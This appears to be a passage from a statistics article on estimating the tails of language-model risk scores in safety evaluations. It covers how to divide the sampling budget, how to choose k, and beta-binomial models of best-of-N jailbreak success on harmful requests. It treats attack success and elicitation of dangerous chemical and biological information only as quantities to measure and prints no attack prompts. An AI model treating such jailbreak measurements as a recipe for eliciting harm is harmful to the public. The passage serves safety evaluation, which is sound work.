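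He tested this on simulated series of 2,000 values with φ = 0.8, estimating the level that one value in 1,000 exceeds. The residual method needs an extra step here, because the series exceeds a high level more often than its shocks do. For shocks with symmetric tails, the ratio of the two exceedance probabilities approaches 1/(1 − φ^(1/γ)).

Drees used two distributions for the shocks, an exact power law with γ = 0.5 and a shifted power law with γ = 0.3, both symmetric around zero. He then repeated the test after adding a small nonlinear term, while the residual method still assumed a linear model. The term is 0.6 times the logarithm of the previous value's absolute value, with the same sign as the previous value, and it is zero when that value lies between −1 and 1. The table gives root mean squared errors, each at the k that minimized it.

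| Series | Shocks | Direct estimate | Estimate from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Exact power law, γ = 0.5 | 15.4 | 6.1 |
| Linear | Shifted power law, γ = 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Slightly nonlinear | Exact power law, γ = 0.5 | 11.9 | 14.9 |
| Slightly nonlinear | Shifted power law, γ = 0.3 | 2.1 | 15.4 |

The true levels for the linear series were about 37.9 and 7.3. When the model was right and the shocks followed an exact power law, using residuals reduced the error by 60%. With shifted shocks, this was slightly less accurate than direct estimation. In the last row, the error from using residuals was more than seven times the direct estimator's.

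An analyst would have been unlikely to notice the nonlinear term. Two standard tests on the residuals, each with a 5% false alarm rate, detected a problem in less than 6% of the series, and a third in at most about 13%. In one typical series the fitted φ was 0.982. With γ = 0.3, the conversion factor 1/(1 − φ^(1/γ)) is 1.9 at φ = 0.8 but 17 at φ = 0.982, so a model that fits the bulk of the data well can still give a badly wrong tail estimate. Drees recommends direct estimation in most applications and advises using residual methods "only with utmost care".

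### What a model of prompt effects would need

For repeated completions, the natural model is X = S · Z, where S is a factor shared by all completions of a prompt and Z is drawn afresh for each one. The analyst could estimate S by the prompt's mean score and divide each score by it, but the residuals would then describe Z, which need not have the same tail index as X. In the running example Z is exponential, so an analyst using only the residuals would conclude that γ is 0, while the pooled scores have γ = 0.5.

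The analyst therefore has to estimate the tails of both S and Z, and the heavier one determines γ. If S has the heavier tail, the prompt means provide a usable estimate of γ, because averaging 20 exponential draws leaves the exponent unchanged. To go from prompt means back to single completions, the analyst also needs E[Z^α], the constant in Breiman's lemma, which depends on α and the whole distribution of Z.

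Standard software can make this worse, because a common regression model for log scores assumes normally distributed prompt effects. S is then lognormal and has γ = 0, so the model rules out the prompt-driven regime whatever the data. An analyst would have to give the prompt effects a distribution that permits a power-law tail, then check that a prompt changes only the scale of its scores, including at the extremes. Few prompts reach the extremes, so the check would be weak and a moderate model error could easily go unnoticed, as it did in Drees's simulations. No published evaluation appears to have tested such a model for estimating a tail index, and direct estimation remains the safer default.

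### Extrapolate from elicitation probabilities

Jones and colleagues reduce each prompt to its elicitation probability p rather than a score. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values of −log(−log p) using the straight-line fit described earlier. A straight line on this scale corresponds to a Gumbel-type tail, which falls exponentially and has γ = 0.

Jones and colleagues fit the line by least squares rather than with the Hill estimator, but the two methods are related. If the line has slope −c, then 1/(−log p) has a power-law tail with index 1/c, which an analyst could estimate with the Hill formula. Neither method gives the tail index of continuous risk scores, because p measures only how often a prompt produces the behavior.

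With only ten values, the Hill estimate of 1/c would have a relative standard error of 32% even if the tail had exactly this form, and a fitted line can hardly do better. Suppose c = 2 and the analyst's forecast for the highest p, extrapolated from 1,000 prompts to 100,000, is 0.5. Moving 1/c by one standard error changes that forecast to 0.24 or 0.72. Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts are sensitive to chance variation in the evaluation set, and that the set may be too small to show the extreme tail.

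Most of their tests used probabilities computed directly from the model's outputs. They also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they measured the fraction of answers that contained a relevant keyword. They used 10,000 queries in total and sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had produced the keyword. They excluded substances for which a preliminary sample had found a query with p of 0.5 or more.

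Jones and colleagues used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability in deployment sets of 1,000 to 10,000. The main text reports an average absolute error of 0.172 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5, but the appendix gives 0.12. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, a factor of about three. Their forecasts of the fraction of queries above a given probability were off by a factor of nearly six on average. They couldn't fit their comparison method, a normal distribution for the transformed probabilities, because too many queries had probabilities too low to measure.

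These results support the straight line over up to a 100-fold range in the number of queries. But the "actual" deployment probabilities also came from repeated sampling, so the test measures how well the method predicts the highest *estimated* probability, which can be much higher than the highest true probability.

### Noise inflates the highest probabilities

Suppose 10,000 prompts all have p = 0.01, and the analyst samples each one 100 times. Most prompts will show zero, one or two occurrences of the behavior, but with so many prompts, a few will show far more by luck. The highest estimate will usually be 0.06 or 0.07. A line through the ten highest estimates would extrapolate to still higher probabilities, even though every prompt is equally risky. With 500 samples per prompt, the highest estimate would still be about 0.03.

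The error comes from selecting the prompts with the highest estimates, which favors those whose estimates happen to be too high. This error matters most when the true probabilities are close to 1/r. If some prompts have a true p near 0.5, 100 samples are enough to estimate p fairly well, and those prompts make up most of the top ten.

The analyst can remove this bias for the selected prompts by using one batch of completions to choose them and a second to estimate their probabilities. In the example, estimates from the second batch would average 0.01. The first batch can still miss some of the riskiest prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by no longer sampling queries that are unlikely to be among the highest. That approach also needs separate samples for selection and estimation.

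Another remedy is shrinkage, which moves uncertain estimates towards the typical value. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) applies it to success rates on 57 mathematics problems by assuming that the rates all come from one Beta distribution. If the fitted distribution has parameters a and b, a prompt with N occurrences in r samples gets the estimate (a + N)/(a + b + r). When all prompts have p = 0.01, the fitted distribution should have very little spread, and every estimate will be close to 0.01. However, shrinkage may lower the estimates for a rare and truly dangerous type of prompt too much, because the Beta distribution doesn't allow for such a type.

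### Zero counts distort the fit

A prompt with p = 0.001 shows no occurrences in 100 samples about 90% of the time. Its estimate is then 0, which has no finite value on the scale −log(−log p). Otherwise, its estimate is 0.01 or more, which is at least ten times too high. Dropping the zeros therefore keeps only the overestimates. Replacing the zeros with a small constant creates an artificial cluster of prompts at that constant.

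If fewer than ten prompts have a nonzero estimate, there are too few points to fit the line. If slightly more do, many of the ten estimates may be 0.01 or 0.02, and the slope then depends mostly on rounding. This is presumably why Jones and colleagues increased the number of samples to 500 for some substances.

Importance sampling reduces the problem by measuring probabilities well below 1/r, but it needs access to the model's weights. Using 500 importance samples per request, Angell and colleagues found a nonzero probability of harm for many requests that 1,000 ordinary samples missed. When they compared importance sampling with 10,000 ordinary samples, they left out requests for which ordinary sampling gave zero and raised all estimates below one in a million to one in a million, so the comparison is a weak test of accuracy at the lowest probabilities.

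The worst prompt can also be forecast without assuming a shape for the tail. If F(t) is the fraction of evaluated prompts with p at or below t, the estimated chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds t is 1 − F(t)^n. With 2,300 evaluated prompts and 5,400 new ones, roughly the sizes Angell and colleagues used, the forecast is 90% if one evaluated prompt exceeds t. It is zero if none does, so this method can't extrapolate beyond the largest observed p.

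### Fit the counts with a beta-binomial model

Modelling the counts directly avoids taking the logarithm of zero or treating N/r as exact. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies across harmful requests according to a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. Given p, the number of successes in r attempts is binomial. They choose a and b to maximize the likelihood of all the counts, so zero successes in 100 attempts is evidence that a request's p is low rather than exactly zero.

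The model gives the conditional exceedance probability directly. A Beta distribution has E[p] = a/(a + b) and E[p²] = a(a + 1)/[(a + b)(a + b + 1)], so

χ = E[p²]/E[p] = (a + 1)/(a + b + 1)

The correlation between two attempts at the same request is 1/(a + b + 1), as Bay and Yearick also derive. In one simulation, Feng and colleagues use a = 0.4 and b = 4, which gives an average p of 0.09 and a χ of 0.26. With these values, 26% of requests would still have no success after 100 attempts, and 11% would have none after 1,000. If every request had p = 0.09, fewer than one in 10,000 would have no success after 100 attempts.

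For large N, the share of requests with no success in N attempts falls like N^(−a). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) had already derived this power law from a Beta distribution of success rates. Feng and colleagues use it to extrapolate from the observed share:

share with no success in N attempts ≈ (share with no success in r attempts) · (r/N)^a

Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, with three attack methods, two models and two judges. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the percentage of requests with at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The average error was 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method that takes each observed success rate as exact had an error of 12.04 points, largely because it predicts no future successes for requests that have had none. When they used only 40 of the requests to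 fit their own method, its error was 2.9 points.

This model and the forecast of Jones and colleagues both use prompt-level probabilities, but the share of requests that resist N attempts depends on the lowest probabilities, which the Beta parameter a controls, while the riskiest prompt depends on the highest. Near p = 1, the chance that a Beta variable exceeds 1 − ε is proportional to ε^b. This is a straight line with slope −b on the scale that Jones and colleagues use, so the two approaches are compatible in form. However, the likelihood fit uses all the requests to estimate b, and most of them have low or moderate p. A good prediction of how many requests resist 1,000 attempts is therefore weak evidence about the riskiest prompt in a million.

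The Beta distribution can also be the wrong model. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports one group of requests with success rates near 1 and another with rates near 0, a pattern that a single Beta distribution couldn't fit even with an allowance for requests that never succeed. The fitting method can also introduce error. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) examines an earlier method that sorts estimated success rates into bins before fitting a Beta distribution, which gave too much weight to the lowest rates when the true rates were spread evenly.

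For the Hill estimator, the beta-binomial model can provide an estimate of χ and hence D, but not γ, because it describes only whether scores exceed one threshold. Pairs of completions also provide an estimate of χ, χ̂, without assuming any distribution for p. If the two estimates disagree, the Beta distribution probably fits poorly, and the analyst should rely on χ̂.

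## Divide the sampling budget and choose k

With an estimate of χ, an analyst can predict how precise a Hill estimate will be before running the evaluation. If a fraction q of completions score above the threshold, m prompts with r completions each give k = q·m·r exceedances on average, and the variance γ²D/k becomes

Var(γ̂) ≈ γ² · [1 + (r − 1)χ] / (q · m · r)

This formula requires χ to be stable above the threshold, as it is in the prompt-driven regime.

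### Extra completions stop helping

The same variance can be written as

Var(γ̂) ≈ (γ²/(q·m)) · [χ + (1 − χ)/r]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as r grows, so for a fixed set of m prompts the variance can't fall below γ²χ/(q·m). With m = 500, q = 0.05, χ = 0.25 and γ = 0.5, the standard error is at least 0.05.

| Completions per prompt, r | Total completions | Standard error assuming independence | Correct standard error |
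|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 0.045 | 0.063 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.022 | 0.054 |
| 100 | 50,000 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| No limit | No limit | 0 | 0.050 |

Going from 20 to 100 completions per prompt requires 40,000 more completions and lowers the standard error by 5%. Adding about 60 prompts with 20 completions each would lower it by the same amount and require only 1,200 more completions.

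The limit applies at a fixed q. If the analyst instead keeps k at 500 while r rises from 20 to 100, the threshold moves from the top 5% to the top 1%, and the standard error more than doubles, from 0.054 to 0.114, despite the extra completions. The higher threshold may still reduce bias.

Medical researchers face the same limit when they randomise whole clinics or villages instead of individuals. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) describes a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 midwifery teams in each arm. If the correlation within teams was 0.005, 22 women per team would be enough to detect a rise in breastfeeding from 40% to 50% with 80% power. If the correlation was 0.07, no number of women per team would be enough, and the smallest rise the trial could detect would be 12 percentage points.

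Their feasibility check carries over to tails. Let k₀ = γ²/SE² be the number of independent exceedances that would give the desired standard error. The design is feasible only if q·m is greater than χ·k₀, and it then needs

r = (1 − χ) / (q·m/k₀ − χ)

For a standard error of 0.04 in the example above, k₀ is 156 and the evaluation needs more than 781 prompts. Just above that minimum, the number of completions is enormous:

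| Prompts, m | Completions per prompt, r | Total completions |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 125 | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11,000 |
| 1,500 | 4 | 6,000 |
| 3,125 | 1 | 3,125 |

### The best number of completions per prompt

The last row is cheapest only if prompts cost little. Let c_p be the cost of a new prompt, including writing and checking it, and let c_c be the cost of generating and judging one completion. A budget B pays for m = B/(c_p + r·c_c) prompts, so the variance is proportional to

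[χ + (1 − χ)/r] · (c_p + r·c_c) = χc_p + (1 − χ)c_c + χc_c·r + (1 − χ)c_p/r

The last two terms are the only ones that depend on r. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

r = √[ (1 − χ)c_p / (χc_c) ]

With χ = 0.25 and c_p = 12c_c, the best r is √36 = 6. The next table uses these values of χ and c_p, γ = 0.5 and q = 0.05 as before, and a budget equivalent to 9,000 completions.

| Completions per prompt, r | Prompts the budget allows | Standard error |
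|---|---|---|
| 1 | 692 | 0.085 |
| 3 | 600 | 0.065 |
| 6 | 500 | 0.061 |
| 12 | 375 | 0.065 |
| 20 | 281 | 0.072 |
| 100 | 80 | 0.127 |

Halving or doubling the best r raises the standard error by only 5%, so the evaluators don't need to know the costs or χ precisely. Using 100 completions per prompt doubles the error.

A’Hern (2021), in *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, examines the same trade-off for clinical measurements. If two measurements of one patient have a correlation of 0.35, measuring every patient twice is equivalent to enrolling 48% more patients. Similarly, with χ = 0.25, sampling a second completion of every prompt is equivalent to using 60% more prompts.

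If obtaining a new prompt uses none of the budget, the formula gives r = 0, so the best feasible choice is r = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a different statistic, assuming that independent prompts can be obtained without using extra budget. A large archive of user requests nearly meets that condition, but a set of expert-written prompts about dangerous chemistry doesn't.

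Experiments on average scores also favour breadth. Messing compared ways of dividing a fixed number of model calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Calling the model three times per question used two-thirds of the budget on repeats and gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that used a pilot to divide the calls between questions and prompt wordings. On a safety benchmark with 141 items, using three prompt wordings and three judges without repeats lowered the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats lowered it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost. These percentages apply to means, and repeats would help more in estimating a tail if the extremes came mainly from exceptional draws.

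### Targets that need many completions

The rule r = 1 is for the pooled tail. Other targets can justify hundreds or thousands of completions per prompt:

- For the tail of one fixed prompt, the whole budget should go to that prompt.
- For the highest of r scores, the evaluation needs at least r completions per prompt, unless the analyst is willing to extrapolate from fewer.
- For a low elicitation probability p, r has to be well above 1/p.

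A related target is the number of completions needed to get the first unsafe answer to a given prompt, which can be very large for a well-protected model. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) saves money by fully sampling only some prompts. It selects each prompt with probability inversely proportional to the square root of its estimated cost, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a prompt that costs four times as much is half as likely to be selected.

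For a fixed list of questions, the evaluators can also draw more completions for some questions than for others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a two-step method. The evaluators first draw a few completions for each question and estimate the standard deviation of its scores. They then divide the total budget among the questions in proportion to those standard deviations.

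Allocating completions by each prompt's estimated standard deviation can fail badly when exceedances are rare. A prompt with p = 0.05 has a 60% chance of producing no exceedance in its first ten completions. Its estimated standard deviation is then zero, so it gets no further completions. Setting a minimum number of completions for every prompt reduces the problem. The analyst must also weight each completion by one over its prompt's number of completions, or prompts with more completions will count too much in the pooled tail. Even a perfect allocation leaves the variance between prompts unchanged.

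### Run a pilot, but don't trust its χ too far

Published evaluations don't report χ for continuous scores, so the evaluators will usually need a pilot with at least two completions per prompt. Suppose a pilot of the running example has 100 prompts with ten completions each. At the top 5% of scores, it gives 50 exceedances from about 25 prompts. The standard error of χ̂ is then about 0.08, so an approximate 95% interval around an estimate of 0.25 runs from 0.09 to 0.41. Dividing the 1,000 completions differently barely changes the standard error, which is 0.07 with 200 prompts and five completions each, and 0.08 with 500 prompts and two each. At the top 1%, the standard error for the 100-prompt pilot is 0.19, so its χ̂ is almost useless.

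That uncertainty matters little for choosing r. With c_p = 12c_c, the best r is 11 at the lower end of the interval and 4 at the upper end. If the true χ is 0.25, using either value raises the standard error by at most about 4% over the best design.

The number of prompts is much more sensitive to χ. To reach a standard error of 0.05 with r = 6, the evaluation needs about 480 prompts if χ is 0.09, 750 if it is 0.25 and 1,020 if it is 0.41. The evaluators should therefore plan for a χ near the upper end of the interval. Copas and Hooper (2021), in *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters*, similarly advise choosing a design with enough power across the whole plausible range of correlations. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* reports that planning with too low a correlation can leave a trial severely underpowered.

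Medical pilots have the same weakness. *Sample size determination for external pilot cluster randomised trials* reports that they include only eight clusters on average. *Intracluster correlation coefficients and coefficients of variation for perinatal outcomes* cites a warning by Donner and Klar against relying on a correlation estimated from fewer than about 40 clusters. For tails, the clusters that count are the prompts with exceedances. In the running example, with the threshold at the top 5%, getting 40 such prompts would require a pilot of about 160 prompts with ten completions each.

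A correlation for yes-or-no outcomes also depends on how common the outcome is, as *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* points out. An exceedance is a yes-or-no outcome whose frequency depends on the threshold, so a χ̂ estimated from the top 5% of scores may not hold for the top 1%. If the pilot's prompts are a random sample from the right population, the evaluators can keep them in the main evaluation.

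### Clustering favours a larger k

Once the scores are in, the analyst has to choose k. A larger k lowers the variance but raises the bias. For many distributions, the bias is approximately b · (k/n)^|ρ|, where b is a constant. The number ρ is negative and measures how fast the tail approaches a power law, with values near zero meaning a slow approach. It has nothing to do with the correlations above. The mean squared error is then

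γ²D/k + b² · (k/n)^(2|ρ|)

Dependence affects only the first term. If D is constant, setting the derivative to zero gives

k = [ γ²D · n^(2|ρ|) / (2|ρ|b²) ]^(1/(1 + 2|ρ|))

The best k therefore grows in proportion to D^(1/(1 + 2|ρ|)). For D = 5.75 and ρ = −1, this factor is 1.8, so if k = 200 is best for independent scores, about 360 is best for clustered ones. The factor is 2.4 for ρ = −0.5 and 1.4 for ρ = −2. The best k is larger for clustered scores because clustering increases the variance, which makes it worth including less extreme scores and accepting more bias to reduce that variance.

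With ρ = −1, raising k from 200 to 360 lowers the root mean squared error by only 12%. Setting k = 360 is also a poor choice for a confidence interval, because the bias is then 0.7 standard errors, and an interval that ignores it would contain the true γ only 89% of the time instead of 95%. A smaller k gives a wider interval with better coverage.

*A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions* (2008) finds an exponent of the same form for an estimator that doesn't change when you add a constant to every score, a property that would be useful for reward models. The best number of observations grows as the variance constant raised to the power 1/(1 + 2γ), with γ in place of |ρ|.

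D can also change with the threshold. If clustering becomes stronger as the threshold falls, extra exceedances reduce the variance by less, and the best k is smaller than the formula gives. In the extreme case where D grows in proportion to k, lowering the threshold adds bias without reducing the variance.

Automatic methods can choose k without the analyst knowing ρ. *On Tail Index Estimation based on Multivariate Data* (2014) describes a sequential method by Drees and Kaufmann and a subsample bootstrap that chooses k to minimize the mean squared error. If such a method treats clustered scores as independent, it will underestimate the random error and choose too small a k. A bootstrap should therefore draw whole prompts, so that scores from the same prompt stay together.

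Chavez-Demoulin and Guillou combine two weighted estimators so that their main biases cancel. For independent data, the lowest variance this method can achieve is γ²(1 − ρ)²/(ρ²k), which is four times the Hill estimator's when ρ = −1. In that case, the correction improves precision only if it lets the analyst use more than four times as many exceedances. They couldn't show that their combination remains the best under dependence, but they still recommend it.

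### One prompt can create a false plateau

Many analysts choose k by eye from a stable stretch of the Hill plot, as *Extremal dependence analysis of network sessions* (2009) did for several measures of internet traffic. When scores cluster, a single prompt can produce such a stretch.

Suppose an evaluation has 200 prompts and 100 completions per prompt. The scores of 199 prompts follow an exact power law with γ = 0.3, and 1% of those scores exceed 5. The remaining prompt, A, has exponentially distributed scores with mean 10, so its tail is light. The table gives approximate expected values.

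| k | Share of exceedances from prompt A | γ̂ from all prompts | γ̂ without prompt A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 81% | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 41 | 74% | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| 57 | 65% | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| 86 | 52% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 163 | 34% | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 260 | 23% | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 486 | 14% | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The estimate stays between 0.47 and 0.50 from k = 41 to k = 163, but no group of scores in this evaluation has a tail index of about 0.5. The estimate is stable because, as k grows, prompt A's log ratios get larger while its share of the exceedances falls, and these changes nearly cancel over this range. The variation is smaller than the usual standard error, which is 0.05 at k = 86, so an analyst would reasonably see a plateau and report γ of about 0.5.

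The error seriously distorts extrapolation. At k = 86, where the threshold is 8, a power law with γ = 0.5 gives more than 16 times the true expected number of scores above 80 from these prompts.

Redrawing the plot without prompt A shows the problem, because the whole curve drops to 0.30. The analyst should redraw it without each of the largest contributors in turn. This repeats, at every k, the leave-one-out calculation used for the standard error. If the plateau remains after every removal, no single prompt created it. If it disappears, the analyst needs more prompts to find out how common prompts like A are. The pooled tail of the population may still be heavier than an index of 0.30 implies, but one such prompt is too few to estimate it.

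### Zhou's 30,000 prompts per model

Zhou planned his toxicity study around the smallest difference in tail index he wanted to detect. He asked whether two language models could have the same average toxicity, both overall and among their worst 10% of completions, but different tail indices. Before the main run, he fixed the sample size, the thresholds and the tests that any claimed difference had to pass.

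The generalized Pareto fit has variance (1 + γ)²/k for independent exceedances. To detect a difference Δ between two models with 80% power at the 5% significance level, each model needs about

k ≥ 15.7 · (1 + γ)² / Δ²

When γ is near zero, detecting a difference of 0.20 requires 393 exceedances per model, 0.10 requires 1,570, and 0.05 requires 6,280. With the threshold at the top 5%, 1,570 exceedances correspond to 31,400 prompts. Zhou used 30,000 prompts with one completion each, which gives about 1,500 exceedances, close enough to 1,570. If γ were 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.10 would require about 3,500 exceedances.

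In a pilot, Zhou added random noise to the internal representation of the prompts in Qwen2.5-3B, one of his four models. He tested 2,000 prompts at each noise level, so the top 5% contained only 100 scores. The estimated tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with moderate noise, a difference of 0.28, and the fit passed a goodness-of-fit test in every condition. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. Zhou could have anticipated this from the variance formula, which gives the pilot difference a standard error of about 0.26, nearly as large as the difference itself.

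Even the two larger estimates were misleading. They came from raw toxicity probabilities, and the apparent heavy tails disappeared when Zhou applied the logit transform, log(s/(1−s)), to the scores. The raw estimates were also unstable. For Mistral-Nemo, the estimate was 1.21 at the top 5% and −1.01 at the top 1%, where 14% of the exceedances were above 0.9, close to the maximum score of 1.

The choice of threshold nearly produced another false result. Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the converted scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. At the top 3%, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139, their intervals didn't overlap, and the pair passed every test except the one for stability. No pair passed at the other four thresholds. Qwen's estimate had a standard deviation of 0.168 across a wider range of thresholds, which is larger than the difference between the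 two models.

Zhou concluded that the tail index didn't distinguish any of these models once he had accounted for their averages. Even with 30,000 prompts, the evidence that their tail indices don't differ is limited. Only one of the six pairs had averages similar enough to compare, and its difference was 0.095 at the top 1%. That threshold leaves 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 his rules required. By his formula, 300 are enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 but not 0.10. His rules also required the estimated difference to exceed 0.10, so in simulations they detected a true difference of 0.10 at most 46% of the time. With a true difference of 0.15 and 1,500 exceedances, they detected it 90% of the time.

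The study is therefore evidence that small samples, ceilings and flexible thresholds can produce false differences, but weaker evidence that the models' tails are the same.

### The same requirement with several completions per prompt

With r completions per prompt instead of one, Zhou's requirement of 1,570 exceedances becomes roughly 1,570 · D. At the top 5% with χ = 0.25, each model would need:

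| Completions per prompt, r | Prompts | Total completions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31,400 | 31,400 |
| 2 | 19,600 | 39,300 |
| 6 | 11,800 | 70,700 |
| 20 | 9,000 | 180,600 |
| No limit | 7,850 | No limit |

An evaluation with 500 prompts can't detect a difference of 0.10 under these assumptions, however many completions it collects.

These figures are only a rough guide, because D comes from the variance of the Hill estimator, while the generalized Pareto fit estimates a scale as well as a tail index. *Some aspects of extreme value theory under serial dependence* (2007) gives some support for using D here. It reports that, for one class of time series, the maximum likelihood estimator has a variance similar to the Hill estimator's, with (1 + γ)² in place of γ². No comparable result appears to exist for repeated completions, so evaluators who plan to use this fit should simulate their design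 first.

Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the requirement. Let χ₁₂ be the probability that a completion from one model exceeds its threshold, given that a completion of the same prompt from the other model does. For the Hill estimator, if both models have the same γ and k and their joint exceedances follow the same power law, the variance of the difference is

2γ² · (D − r·χ₁₂) / k

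With χ = 0.25 and χ₁₂ = 0.15, the minimum number of prompts falls from 7,850 to about 3,100.

### What to report

The table below lists the essential numbers for judging a tail estimate from repeated sampling. Kaur would add the smallest effect the test could detect, chosen before the run. The example values are for the earlier evaluation in which 40 prompts produced 200 exceedances, and they assume a total of 200 prompts with 100 completions each.

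| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompts, m, and the population they represent | 200, drawn at random from user requests |
| Completions per prompt, r | 100 |
| Exceedances, k | 200, the top 1% of scores |
| Prompts with at least one exceedance | 40 |
| Largest share of exceedances from one prompt | 30% |
| Extremal index, θ̂ | 0.20 |
| Conditional exceedance probability, χ̂ | 0.24 |
| Variance inflation factor, D̂ | 24.9 |
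| Estimate, interval and method | 0.50, from 0.25 to 1.00, on the logarithmic scale with D̂ from the counts |
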